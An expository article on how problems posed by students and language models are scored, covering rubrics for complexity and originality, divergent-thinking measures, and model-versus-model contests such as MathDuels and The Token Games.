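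Many competition problems state the answer, so Sivakumar and colleagues reworded them to remove it. For example, in one problem, 997 points lie in a plane, with a red dot at the midpoint of every pair. The original task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red dots, and the new task is to find the minimum number. When they could not reword a problem this way, the model had to decide whether a statement was true or false.

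In the main test, the models translated each problem into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. When the researchers supplied the answer, GPT-4.1 incorporated it correctly in 79% of its first attempts. When the model had to work out the answer itself, the figure fell to 27%. DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 80% to 31%. Both models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the percentages are out of date, but the comparison still shows how much their apparent translation skill depended on having the answer.

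In a separate test, the models had to give only the answer, as a short Lean statement, and fewer than 4% of first attempts passed. This does not mean that answering alone is harder, because the researchers used a strict formal check for these answers but a language model to grade the translations, and because the models often wrote extra definitions instead of an answer.

ConjectureBench separates two parts of solving a problem, finding an answer and proving it. Sivakumar and colleagues give the example of x² − 4x = 0, where a model could conjecture that x = 0 and prove that this works but miss the solution x = 4. But a model could get every answer right without posing any problems of its own.

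An evaluator could turn the red dots into a posing task by describing the points and their midpoints and asking for a problem. One model might generate the competition's question, which was how few red dots there can be. Another might generate a question about which arrangements give the fewest (evenly spaced points on a line are one), or about what happens if the dots are a third of the way along instead of halfway. The evaluator would then need a way to decide which question is best.

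## Scoring posed problems by their features

Raters have usually judged posed problems by visible features, such as how many problems a person wrote, how unusual they are and how many steps they take to solve. Psychologists and mathematics educators have scored different features, even when using the same kind of task. In 1962 Getzels and Jackson gave people stories about real situations and asked them to pose mathematics problems from the information. According to Silver, they scored each problem by the number and type of arithmetic operations in its solution, and treated the result as a measure of creativity. In 1974 Balka used a similar task but counted the problems, sorted them into categories and checked how rare they were.

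### Two schemes and four problems

Balka's three scores come from tests of divergent thinking. Fluency is the number of problems a person poses, flexibility is the number of categories they fall into, and originality is how rare they are among everyone's responses. A rater can calculate all three without judging whether the problems are good.

Mathematics educators usually score each response in stages. *Impact of prompts on students' mathematical problem posing* (Cai, Ran and colleagues, 2023) follows a procedure that Silver and Cai published in 1996. Raters first check whether the response is a mathematical question and, if so, whether it is solvable, meaning that it gives enough information and doesn't contradict itself. They then measure the complexity of the solvable problems, mainly by counting the relations a solver has to work through.

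One of their situations is a car journey in which Jerome drives 50 miles, Elliot drives twice as far as Jerome, and Arturo drives 80 miles more than Elliot. Asking how far Elliot drove involves one relation, because the solver only has to double Jerome's distance. Asking how far the three drove in total involves three relations, because the solver has to find Elliot's distance, find Arturo's, and add up all three distances.

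The table shows how four invented problems about this journey score under both schemes, assuming that each person drove a single stretch and that 100 students took the test.

| Problem | Answer | Relations | Students who posed it | Rank by complexity | Rank by rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far did the three drive in total? | 330 miles | 3 | 40 | 3 | 4 |
| If each had driven 10 miles more, how far would each have gone, and how far in total? | 60, 110 and 190 miles; 360 in total | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
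| How much fuel did they use? | Not enough information | None counted | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Who was driving at the halfway point? | Arturo | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The fuel question ranks first for rarity. It ranks last for complexity because it is unsolvable, and mathematics educators stop scoring a problem once they find that it can't be solved. The question about 10 extra miles ranks first for complexity, though it mostly repeats the same addition.

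The halfway question ranks second under both schemes, though it is arguably the best of the four. It can be answered even though it seems to lack information about who drove first. Arturo drove 180 of the 330 miles, so he was driving at mile 165 whatever the order. The question also leads to a general rule that anyone who drives more than half the way in one stretch must be driving at the midpoint.

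Psychologists score people rather than single problems. Under a common rule, an idea earns a point for originality if no more than 3% of the group had it. A student who posed all four problems would get 4 for fluency, 3 for flexibility (distances, fuel and the order of driving) and 2 for originality. A student who posed only the halfway question would get 1 on each score. A student who asked about fuel and then about ten routine distances would get 11 for fluency, 2 for flexibility and 1 for originality, matching or beating the student with the halfway question on every score.

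### What makes a problem good

The qualities that make the halfway question attractive are close to the ones mathematicians look for. In *Approaches to Supporting and Measuring Mathematical Problem Posing*, Zhang, Stylianides and Stylianides contrast two ways of judging a problem. The more common way is to judge, from the solver's point of view, whether the problem is solvable, difficult or complex. The other is used by mathematicians choosing what to work on, who look for surprise, novelty, simplicity and fruitfulness (whether the problem leads to further mathematics).

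Zhang, Stylianides and Stylianides reviewed 39 studies, published between 1990 and mid-2021, on ways to improve how students and teachers pose mathematical problems. They counted how many studies used each criterion to assess the posed problems, and a study could use several.

| Criterion | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Type of problem | 12 |
| Difficulty or complexity | 11 |
| Number of problems | 10 |
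| Creativity (including originality and flexibility) | 9 |
| Variety of strategies | 9 |
| Solvability | 3 |
| Cognitive demand | 3 |
| Openness to several solutions | 3 |
| Clarity of expression | 2 |

The list omits surprise, simplicity and fruitfulness, although one of the studies taught these criteria to trainee teachers. Studies that share a criterion may also apply it differently. For example, some studies counted every problem, while others counted only the correct, plausible or reasonable ones. The student who posed all four problems about the car journey would score 4 under the first rule and probably 3 under the others.

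Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is no standard measure of problem-posing competence, and no standardized test comparable to PISA and TIMSS, the large international tests of problem solving. They attribute this to a lack of agreement about what makes a problem good. *A Qualitative Meta-Analysis of Assessment Frameworks of Mathematical Problem-Posing Skills* (Haghjoo and Reyhani, 2022) reviews 25 studies, identifies nine common criteria and proposes a framework with eleven. With so many schemes available, an evaluator could probably find one that ranks a favored student or model first.

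Complexity is a popular measure partly because raters can count it, but a higher count doesn't always mean that a problem needs more reasoning. Leavy and Hourigan found that many two-step problems just added a second routine operation and needed no more reasoning than one-step problems. A problem with many desirable features can also be unsuitable for its purpose. In several of the reviewed studies, trainee teachers wrote problems like this that were too hard for the children they had in mind.

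Criteria based on the solver also make it harder to separate posing from solving. A student who cannot work out the answer to their own problem may not notice that it lacks information, and so lose posing marks because of weak solving. Some of the correlation between posing and solving scores would therefore come from the scoring rule.

Mathematicians' criteria depend less on solving, but raters may find them harder to agree on. In Cai and colleagues' study, two raters independently checked whether questions were mathematical and solvable, and their agreement was between 0.89 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect. Raters usually agree less about creativity. In *CreativityPrism*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested language models on tasks such as writing stories and finding uses for objects. They kept a measure only if three human raters reached an agreement of at least 0.4, where 0 is what chance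 would produce. Nine of the eleven agreement figures they report for the measures they kept are between 0.40 and 0.48. They dropped originality from one test because the raters agreed too little about it. The two studies used different statistics and tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a gap this wide suggests that raters judge originality less reliably than they count steps.

### When the length of the list drives the score

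Psychologists' scores avoid much of this disagreement, because a computer could do most of the counting. Whether they measure problem finding is another matter. Abdulla Alabbasi, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues (2021), in *Which Divergent Thinking Index Is More Associated With Problem Finding Ability?*, gave three tests to 90 sixth graders in Bahrain, with no time limit:

- In the problem generation test, students listed as many problems as they could, real or imaginary, about home and school, life situations, and health.
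- In the uses test, they listed uses for a spoon, a wheel and a toothbrush.
- In the figural test, they looked at abstract drawings, such as a spiral, and listed what each might represent.

The researchers scored every test for fluency, flexibility and originality. In the problem generation test, originality correlated with fluency at 0.96 or 0.98, depending on how rare a problem had to be to earn a point, because a longer list has more chances to include something rare. If one in five of every student's problems is rare, a student who lists 10 problems gets 2 points for originality and a student who lists 30 gets 6, although their problems are equally original on average. Flexibility also correlated with fluency, at 0.93, so the three scores contained little more information than the number of problems alone.

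Dividing the number of rare problems by the total number of problems would remove this advantage, but it would give a perfect score to a student who wrote only a single, rare problem.

The correlations between the tests' fluency scores are more surprising. The uses test and the figural test are both supposed to measure divergent thinking, whereas the problem generation test is supposed to measure problem finding.

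| Tests | What they are meant to measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Uses and figural | The same ability | 0.16 |
| Uses and problem generation | Different abilities | 0.70 |
| Figural and problem generation | Different abilities | 0.14 |

Discriminant validity requires the opposite pattern, and chance is unlikely to explain the observed one. With 90 students, the plausible range for the true correlation is about −0.05 to 0.36 for the observed 0.16, and about 0.58 to 0.79 for the observed 0.70.

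The figural test was less reliable than the others, but this explains very little of the gap. Its fluency score had a reliability of 0.73 after the researchers removed the worst of its three drawings, compared with 0.93 for the uses test. Correcting for the unreliability of both scores raises the correlation only from 0.16 to about 0.19.

A better explanation is that the scores partly reflect the format of the tests. In both the uses test and the problem generation test, students are given something familiar, such as a spoon or school, and list their ideas about it. Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues suggest that the two correlate partly because students have to write their answers. Writing speed can't fully explain the correlation, since students also had to list their interpretations of the drawings in the figural test. The uses and problem generation tests may also correlate because both,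 unlike the figural test, require students to recall everyday experiences in response to a few words.

Interpreting drawings and thinking of uses for objects may also be different abilities, despite their common label. In that case, the 0.16 would be weaker evidence about format. But the 0.70 would still be weak evidence that problem finding is related to divergent thinking, because nobody has shown how much of it comes from the similar instructions.

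The researchers acknowledge that the similarity between the tasks may have inflated the correlation. They are less concerned about this because they scored flexibility and originality as well as fluency, but those scores tracked fluency almost exactly, so they do little to rule out inflation. This overlap also makes the study's main conclusion, that flexible thinking matters most for finding problems, hard to accept. Flexibility on the uses test correlated with fluency in problem generation at 0.74, barely more than the 0.70 for fluency on the uses test.

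Similarly, in a 1994 study by Ambrosio, which Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues summarize, divergent thinking correlated at 0.41 with the number of problems people found and at −0.08 with the quality of those problems. People who listed more ideas on the divergent thinking test also tended to list more problems, but their problems were no better.

### Scoring problems that a model poses

The number of problems in a list is even less informative when a language model writes it. A model could ask about the car journey with 10 extra miles, then 11, then 12, and keep raising its fluency score this way. The count would reflect the model's output limit or its estimate of how many problems the evaluator wanted.

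A fixed quota removes this advantage. Cai and colleagues asked for exactly three problems about the car journey, but some students ran out of ideas or patience. About 6% left the first space blank, and 13% the third. Models should rarely leave blanks, so a quota ought to work better for them. The evaluator would still need to limit how much computing each model could use, or one model might draft thousands of problems before submitting its three.

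The wording of the request also has to stay the same. When Cai and colleagues asked other students for an easy, a somewhat difficult and a difficult problem, 21% of the solvable problems changed a condition of the story, up from 13% with the first wording. A model given the second wording could therefore look better at posing complex problems than an equally good model given the first.

Even with a quota, the remaining scores may measure much the same thing. Hou and colleagues gave 17 language models a version of the Torrance test of divergent thinking. The models' scores for fluency, flexibility and elaboration (the amount of detail) correlated with one another at 0.84 or more. The correlations may be high partly because the same two language models graded all three. Adding the three scores together would count much of the same information three times.

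#### Rare compared with what

Hou and colleagues point out that any measure of novelty depends on what a problem is compared with. Suppose that in 40 of 100 attempts, a model asks who was driving at the halfway point, a question only two of the 100 students asked. The question is rare among the students' problems but common among the model's own.

A rarity score also depends on the size of the group. One rule in the sixth-grade study gave points for ideas that 1% of the group had. In a group of 90, a single student is more than 1%, so the rule presumably rewarded only ideas that nobody else had. In a group of 1,000, ten people could have the same idea and all get points.

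When rarity is measured against a pool of human problems, a model may also score well just by writing the way models tend to write. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, had 12 language models write 360 competition-style problems, and mapped them by similarity of meaning alongside problems from American school competitions. The two sets mostly occupied different areas of the map. Evaluators could reduce this effect by including many models' problems in the pool. They should also settle the pool before testing begins, because otherwise adding each new model's problems would change the older models' scores.

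An evaluator can also ask an expert to judge novelty instead of calculating rarity. *GAUSS* (2025), a benchmark of mathematical skills for language models, includes a problem-posing task marked from 0 to 2. A valid problem gets 0 if it closely follows standard material, 1 if it reframes or extends known ideas, and 2 if it is original and opens a path for further exploration. This scale is much closer to the mathematicians' criteria than rarity is. But a rater has to know the standard material well to apply it, and with only three marks, many strong models could get the same score.

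A language model can rate posed problems, but its ratings of how interesting they are may not match people's. Mishra and colleagues asked 63 people to rate competition problems for interest and difficulty. For the average person, difficulty ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in interest ratings, compared with 90% or more for the reasoning models in the study. An evaluator who asked one of these models to score interest would therefore mostly have received a measure of difficulty. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so anyone using a newer one as a judge should repeat the check.

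#### Raters who cannot solve the problem

Even solvability can depend on the rater. *Agentic Retrieval and Reinforcement Learned Equation Chains* (Mittra, 2026) presents a system that links several physics equations and has a language model turn them into a word problem. Fifty engineering students each rated one problem from this system and one from each of four ordinary language models. They marked a problem solvable if they felt it was, and rated its hardness from 0 to 2.

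Mittra's system posed the hardest problems, with an average difficulty of 1.75, while the other models averaged between 0.24 and 0.55. The students rated 91.38% of its problems as solvable, compared with 94.15% for the best of the other models. Mittra suggests that the rate was lower because the language model sometimes left necessary quantities out of the wording, and because the students sometimes mistook hard but solvable problems for unsolvable ones.

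Both are plausible, but Mittra did not measure how often either happened. The gap is small, amounting to one or two problems with 50 students. Harder problems also did not consistently get lower solvability ratings, since the two models with the easiest problems were rated slightly lower than Mittra's system.

The students also made the opposite mistake. In one example from the paper, a golf ball leaves the club at 30 metres per second and later bounces to a height of 15 metres, and the solver must find the ball's mass. The information given doesn't determine the mass, yet the rater marked the problem as solvable. A rater who goes by feel can accept an impossible problem because it looks routine, as well as penalize a solvable one that is merely hard. For example, someone who missed the argument about Arturo would rank the halfway question last, along with the fuel question.

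Evaluators could require every problem to come with a solution, but then the posing score would depend even more on the model's solving ability. A separate solver avoids this if it is strong enough. Automatic checkers also make mistakes. The one in *Elementary Math Word Problem Generation using Large Language Models* (2025) recognized about 88% of the solvable problems in a manual check of 200 and rejected the rest. Evaluators could also let raters answer "can't tell" and pass those problems to a stronger solver or an expert.

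Removing unsolvable problems before rating can hide a real difference between models. Mishra and colleagues removed them by hand from a set of 90 problems written by three models, then asked people to rate how interesting the rest were. The averages were 59 out of 100 for Mistral 7B, a small model, and 62 and 63 for two much stronger ones, a difference well within chance. A model that wrote twenty unsolvable problems and ten good ones could score as well as one that wrote thirty good ones. Evaluators who filter problems should report how many of each model's problems were removed, or score those problems as zero.

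#### Letting the poser choose

Evaluators can also stop long lists from dominating by scoring only the problem that the poser considers its best. Suppose two models each write ten problems about the car journey, and experts mark them out of 10. Model A's problems average 4, but it chooses one that the experts gave a 9. Model B's average 6, and it chooses one with a 6. Model B wins if the evaluator averages all ten problems, and Model A wins if only the chosen ones count. Scoring only the chosen problem is more useful for someone who has time to pursue just one research question.

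The best-choice score combines two skills, writing good problems and recognizing them. To separate these, the evaluator can report the average mark as well as the mark for the chosen problem. If Model A repeatedly chose problems much better than its average, it would be good at recognizing good problems. The comparison needs many different situations because a single good choice could be luck.

Recognizing good problems may be the harder part for models. Mishra and colleagues compared language models' interest ratings of model-written problems with people's ratings. The highest correlation for any model was 0.34, which could have arisen by chance, although several of the same models had matched people's average ratings of human-written problems well. A model that can judge human-written problems may therefore still be poor at choosing among its own.

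## Scoring AI problem setters by how often others fail

The engineering students who rated Mittra's physics problems sometimes misjudged whether a problem was solvable, and experts often disagree about originality. An evaluator can avoid such ratings by giving the problems to other models and counting how often they fail. Mathematicians once did something similar. In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia to a contest in which each man set thirty problems and had fifty days to work on his rival's. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's problems, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's.

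*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) recounts this contest and describes a modern version in which 19 language models wrote problems for one another. Each model received one rating for writing problems and another for solving them.

### How MathDuels works

Each model wrote 30 problems, five in each of six areas of mathematics, and each problem took at least three prompts. First the model wrote its own instructions for creating a hard problem in the given area. Then it used them to write a problem and its answer, which had to be a single mathematical expression. Finally it rewrote the problem to make it harder.

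Every model except the author then tried to solve the problem, and a program compared their answers with the author's. If any answer didn't match, a verifier (GPT-5.4-high) checked whether the problem had a unique, well-defined solution. If it did, the verifier chose the correct answer from those submitted, even if this meant overruling the author. The verifier discarded 11 of the 570 problems as flawed, which left 559 with 18 solvers each, or 10,062 attempts.

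Xu and colleagues turned these attempts into ratings with a Rasch model, a statistical model in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the solver's ability minus the problem's difficulty. If s is the ability and d the difficulty, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

For example, take a solver with an ability of 2 and two problems with difficulties of 1 and 3.

| Problem | Difficulty | Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success |
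|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 73% |
| B | 3 | −1 | 1 / (1 + e^1) = 27% |

In practice nobody knows the abilities and difficulties beforehand, so a program searches for the values that best explain who solved what. Suppose the solver gets A right and B wrong. With the values in the table, the chance of this result is 0.73 × 0.73, or about 53%. If the difficulties were swapped, it would be 0.27 × 0.27, or about 7%, so the values in the table fit the result better. The program makes this comparison for all 10,062 attempts at once.

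A model's author rating is the average difficulty of its problems. If one model wrote both A and B, its rating is 2. But if the model answered its own problem B incorrectly, B counts for at most the average difficulty of the problems the model answered correctly. Here that average is 1, so B counts as 1 and the model's rating falls to 1. Without this cap, a model could gain credit for hard problems that it had specified incorrectly.

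The published ratings use the chess rating scale, on which a solver rated 400 points above a problem has ten-to-one odds of solving it.

Two features of the method affect what the author rating means. When the same solvers attempt two problems, a Rasch model sets the difficulties by how many solvers succeed, not which ones, so a problem that only the three strongest solvers fail gets the same difficulty as one that only the three weakest fail. And if everyone solves a problem, its difficulty cannot be estimated from the attempts alone, because any very low value would fit them. Xu and colleagues add a small penalty for extreme difficulties to keep the estimate finite. Every solver succeeded on about 39% of the valid problems, so the ratings of weaker authors depend partly on the size of the penalty.

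### The best solver and the best author

The table shows four of the 19 models. "High" and "low" refer to how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

| Model | Solver rating | Solver rank | Author rating | Author rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-high | 2268 | 1 | 1473 | 2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-high | 2214 | 2 | 1624 | 1 |
| Grok-4.20-high | 1950 | 7 | 1020 | 19 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-low | 1264 | 19 | 1226 | 8 |

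GPT-5.4-high was the best solver, but Gemini-3.1-Pro-high wrote the hardest problems, which the other models solved 62.9% of the time on average. Grok-4.20-high was a good solver but ranked last as a problem setter. It may not be the worst setter, because the next model is only 12 points ahead and each rating is based on about 30 problems. But it was clearly in the bottom group, far below models that solved about as well.

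Xu and colleagues conclude that authoring and solving are "partially decoupled". The two ratings still correlate at about 0.6 across the 19 models.

Technical problems were sometimes easier than less technical ones. GPT-5.2-high wrote a topology question full of specialized terms, and 17 models solved it. It also asked how many ways there are to colour the 12 corners of a regular polygon red, blue and green if each colour appears four times, neighbours always differ, and going round the polygon each colour follows each other colour exactly twice. Colourings that match after a rotation or reflection count as the same. Only 11 models solved this one. Xu and colleagues suggest that models could follow a standard method for the topology question once they recognized it, but had to find a way to count the colourings.

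At the easy end, Claude-Opus-4.6-high asked for the probability that the first king in a shuffled deck comes before the second queen, given that it comes before the first jack. Every model solved this problem. Only the order of the kings, queens and jacks matters, and a short calculation gives 10/11.

Strong new models also made the test harder. For 27.6% of the problems written by the two newest models, GPT-5.4-high and Gemini-3.1-Pro-high, at least one of the three previously best solvers failed, compared with 8.0% of the problems written by the other models. This kind of benchmark can therefore stay difficult for longer than a fixed list of questions as models improve. Xu and colleagues host a public leaderboard where new models can be added. The ratings here come from their 2026 paper, and newer models have since surpassed the ones it tested.

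### How much of the score comes from the prompts

Xu and colleagues also had the four best authors write problems with fewer prompts. The table shows how often solvers failed, with and without the ability to run code.

| What the author had to do | Failures without code | Failures with code |
|---|---|---|
| Write a problem directly | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| Write instructions first, then follow them | 9.5% | 6.9% |
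| Do both, then make the problem harder | 25.0% | 21.1% |

Because code helped only a little, long arithmetic can't be the main reason the problems were hard. The prompts mattered much more. Going from one prompt to the full procedure raised the failure rate without code from 5.1% to 25.0%, a roughly sixfold increase in the odds of failure. If all the problems in each set were equally hard, this would correspond to a rise of about 320 rating points, compared with a gap of 604 points between the best and worst authors in the main experiment.

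The author rating therefore measures a model together with the prompting procedure. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, since all 19 models received the same prompts. Grok-4.20-high might write easy problems because it knows few hard ones or because it gains little from being asked to make them harder. Xu and colleagues report the failures for the four authors together, so their results don't show whether fewer prompts would change the ranking. An evaluator could find out by rating every author twice, once with the single prompt and once with the full procedure.

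### An earlier league of eight models

In *League of LLMs*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller contest in mathematics and programming. Eight models took turns setting a question for the other seven to answer, and the models then graded one another's answers. In programming, a model's solving score was the average mark it received out of 100. Its question-setting score was the average mark the others received on its questions, so a lower score indicated harder questions.

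OpenAI's o3-mini ranked second at solving, with an average of 79.5, but its questions were among the easiest for the other models. Guo and colleagues call this profile "strong solver, weak question setter". Gemini-2.5-pro-exp did well at both solving and setting questions.

The evidence for this profile is thin. The researchers ran the contest five times, and each model set one programming question per run, so o3-mini's results as a question setter come from only five questions. The graders marked efficiency and readability as well as correctness, so a low mark could come from untidy code.

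The simple average also favours strong solvers. No model answers its own questions, so the best solver's questions are answered only by weaker models. The published solving scores imply that, if all the questions had been equally hard, the other models would have averaged about 70 on questions from Gemini-2.5-pro-exp, the best solver, and 75 on those from qwen2.5-max, the weakest. Gemini would have looked like the better setter by five points even though its questions were no harder. This bias can't explain o3-mini's result, because o3-mini was the second-best solver and leaving it out should have made its questions look slightly harder than average. MathDuels reduces the bias by estimating the solvers' abilities along with the questions' difficulties.

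### Hard problems and interesting problems

The question about who was driving at the halfway point of a three-person car journey would do badly in MathDuels because every model would probably solve it. It would rank alongside the question about the total distance, although only the halfway question leads to a general rule.

The opposite can happen too. Guo and colleagues present one of Gemini-2.5-pro-exp's mathematics questions as an example of professional-level work. The question assigns each whole number −1 if the sum of its base-3 digits is odd and +1 if the sum is even. It uses this sequence to build an infinite series, and the solver must find a particular value of the resulting function. Most of the models failed to solve it.

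Every place value in base 3 (1, 3, 9, 27 and so on) is odd, so the digit sum is odd exactly when the number itself is odd. The elaborate rule just produces −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on. The function is a standard variant of the Riemann zeta function, and the answer is −1/2. Gemini's reference answer left the value as an infinite sum, which suggests that Gemini missed the simplification. A grader might not see that this sum equals −1/2. The question was hard for the other models mainly because the rule disguised a standard function, and counting failures gave Gemini credit for that disguise.

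Difficulty and quality often go together. In *AutoCode*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had language models create programming contest problems by changing existing ones, and asked elite human competitors to grade the results. The experts' quality ratings correlated with difficulty at up to 0.60. They correlated at only 0.07 with the quality judgments of o3, one of the models, although the experts agreed with one another at 0.71. Difficulty was therefore a much better substitute for expert judgment than o3's ratings were.

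Part of the 0.60 comes from the grading guide, however, because it reserved the two highest quality grades for problems that were, among other things, "moderately difficult" or "appropriately challenging". The experts also noticed that the models mostly combined known algorithms and made problems laborious to program, and less often came up with a problem that depended on a clever observation, a difference that a difficulty score would miss.

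Rewarding a problem setter when others fail strengthens the incentive to write hard but dull problems. In *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), 18 models challenged one another with programming puzzles. Each puzzle is a short program that checks an input, and the solver has to find an input that passes. The two strongest puzzle setters favoured cryptography. GPT-5.4 used hashing in 48% of its puzzles. A hash function turns any text into a short code from which the text is very hard to recover. A puzzle setter can pick a text, compute its code and ask for a text that produces the same code. Such puzzles are difficult almost by design, but they are very similar to one another.

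People who write questions to defeat models face the same temptation, and organizers have tried to limit it with rules. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) accepted a question from its human contributors only if at most three of five models solved it. It also excluded questions that were hard only because of the computation involved, or that models failed merely because they misread a symbol, such as a variable called π. Such rules filter out some problems that are hard in uninteresting ways, but someone still has to judge whether the remaining problems are worth working on.

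### The need for an answer

Counting failures requires knowing which solvers failed, so MathDuels can only accept problems whose answer is a single expression, and the Leipzig rules exclude proofs. A student who notices that the number of party guests is always a multiple of three and asks why has posed a good problem, but it would not qualify under either set of rules. Erdős's 1946 conjecture about points in a plane would also have been ineligible, because nobody knew the answer.

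The problem must also be solvable and its answer correct. Otherwise, a setter could easily make every solver fail by leaving out a necessary fact. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), a model being trained to write problems earns a reward when solvers fail, but only if a verifier has accepted the problem. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) describes a system that rewrites programming problems to make other models fail, and rejects any rewrite that changes the answer, drops a necessary limit or makes the problem impossible.

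These methods depend on accurate checks of the problems. In MathDuels, the verifier was also a contestant and the best solver. To see how much this mattered, Xu and colleagues had Gemini-3.1-Pro-high repeat the checks on 414 problems. The two verifiers agreed on whether to keep a problem 97.5% of the time. But the remaining 2.5% is about ten problems, and the original verifier discarded only 11 of all 570, so the two could agree on nearly every sound problem and still disagree about most of the flawed ones. For the problems that both kept, they agreed on the correct answer 99.4% of the time. A human check of the two problems on which their answers differed found that each verifier had been wrong once.

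A few mistakes of this kind could affect an author's rating. If a flawed problem gets through and no one solves it, it may count as the hardest problem on its author's list of 30.

### Which solvers have to fail

A problem's difficulty depends on who is trying to solve it. *Ask-E* (2026), which describes a test of question writing, uses the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that is useless for comparing models because all of them would fail. *Ask-E* appeared in August, and in November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the hypothesis, which Alpöge had found with Claude.

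A Rasch model is supposed to account for how strong the solvers are. If better solvers enter, the model should give them higher ability estimates and keep the difficulty estimates about the same. But this works only if all solvers find roughly the same problems hard. A trick question that confuses just one company's models would break that assumption, and so would a puzzle that depends on remembering a particular number. GPT-5.5 once hid Bitcoin's first block in a puzzle, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved it by recalling the number rather than searching through billions of candidates.

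Henniger and Poesia tested this assumption by giving the valid puzzles from their tournament to three models to solve outside the duels. One of them, Grok 4 Fast, had also competed in the tournament. The table shows how often each model solved the puzzles written by four problem setters.

| Author | GPT-5.4 Nano | Grok 4 Fast | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 2% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 22% | 72% |
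| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 73% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 98% |

The percentages vary widely between solvers, but the order of the authors is almost the same. Across all 18 authors, each solver's failures on an author's puzzles correlated at between 0.87 and 0.98 with how often that author had defeated its opponents in the tournament. Henniger and Poesia also found no sign that models were better at solving puzzles written by models from their own company. An author's rank therefore seems to depend little on which language models solve its puzzles, at least for puzzles of this kind. The ranking might differ if people solved them, since people and models may find different things hard.

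Some developers deliberately measure how often a single model fails. *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026) describes a method that looks for patterns in a model's mistakes, such as trouble with modular arithmetic, and then writes problems to match. The measure is how often that model fails them. This is useful for finding the model's weaknesses, but a high failure rate might be a poor guide to how often other solvers would fail the same problems.

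### Does writing a hard problem require solving it?

If a model has to solve its own problems, its solving skill will limit its score as a problem setter. Zhou and colleagues argue that setting a contest problem involves all the challenges of solving one, and more. The error-analysis project also found that more capable models tended to write much harder problems.

Yet models do write sound problems that they can't solve. These made up about 4.2% of the problems in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. In MathDuels, Kimi-K2.5 set the problem of counting the subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 that contain no two numbers differing by 1, 2, 10 or 11. This is the same as counting the ways to choose hours on a clock face so that no two are within two hours of each other. Kimi answered 199, but the correct answer is 98, which 16 models found.

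Xu and colleagues say a similar mistake by DeepSeek-V3.2 demonstrates that posing a coherent problem is a distinct capability from solving it. One wrong answer is weak evidence for that, because a model can fail a problem it usually gets right. But it does show that a problem setter doesn't need the right answer to write a good question.

Some problems are also much easier to write than to solve. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is quicker than finding those two factors from 8,051. GPT-5.4 based one of its puzzles on factoring a far larger number, and its opponent failed to find a factor. Hash puzzles work the same way. When Henniger and Poesia asked GPT-5.4 to solve its own valid puzzles without its notes, it solved only 83% of them, although it had supplied a correct solution to every one. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, a small model also learned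 to write problems that challenged models up to eight times its size.

How much solving skill affects the score therefore depends partly on what happens when the author's own answer is wrong.

| Project | Consequence of a wrong answer by the author |
|---|---|
| MathDuels | The problem still counts, but for no more than the average of those the author answered correctly |
| The Token Games | The author loses the round |
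| AutoCode | The automatic check is meant to remove the problem |

The Token Games rule makes it especially hard for authors to win. Across the tournament, authors gave wrong solutions to 28.2% of their own puzzles and opponents solved another 55.6%, so authors won only about one round in six. Gemini 3 Flash gave wrong solutions to about half of its puzzles, which suggests that it overestimated what it could solve, and it won about 12% of its rounds as author. Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong only 3% of the time, but opponents solved almost all of its puzzles, and it won fewer than 2% of its rounds as author. Neither win rate shows whether the model lost mostly because its own solutions were wrong or because its puzzles were too easy. An evaluator who wants to measure problem posing should report wrong solutions separately or have a stronger model supply the answers.

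### What a failure score measures

An author rating estimates how hard a model can make problems for other models when the problems need checkable answers and the model writing them follows a given procedure. The rating depends on how well the model knows what solvers find difficult, how carefully it states problems and, to an extent that varies with the rules, how well it can solve them. It doesn't measure whether the model can find a question that nobody has asked or recognize one that matters.

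For some purposes, such as testing strong models, difficulty is close to what the user wants, because the test needs problems that those models sometimes get wrong. But a problem that none of them solves is no better for comparing them than one that they all solve. In *Ask-E*, an author succeeds only when some of the models it is testing answer correctly and others don't. One way to score this is p(1 − p), where p is the share of solvers who succeed. The table applies both approaches to four problems with 18 solvers each.

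| Solvers who succeed | Rank by difficulty | Split score, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 18 | 4 | 0 |

The split score removes the reward for impossible problems, so it relies less on a verifier. It also requires a different skill, since the setter has to judge the solvers' ability and aim between the strongest and the weakest. But a coin-flip question, which about half the solvers would get right by luck, would also score 0.25. An evaluator could detect this by asking the question again, because the same models should succeed the second time if the question separates them by ability.

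## Scoring research questions with unknown answers

Nobody yet knows the answers to research questions, so evaluators can't score them by counting failures. Someone has to judge the question, usually before anyone has worked on it. Evaluators have used both experts and language models as judges, and in either case the score depends on the judge as well as on the question.

### One question on a four-part rubric

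In the 40 wheat fields, the two with the most earthworms had the worst harvests. Suppose a model detects this anomaly and generates the question, "Do very large numbers of earthworms harm wheat, or do worms multiply where a crop has already failed?" The table shows how a hypothetical judge might score this question from 0 to 3 on four criteria.

| Criterion | Score | Reason | What the judge has to work out |
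|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 2 | The judge knows of studies on worms and yields, but none on unusually high counts | Whether a known result already settles the question |
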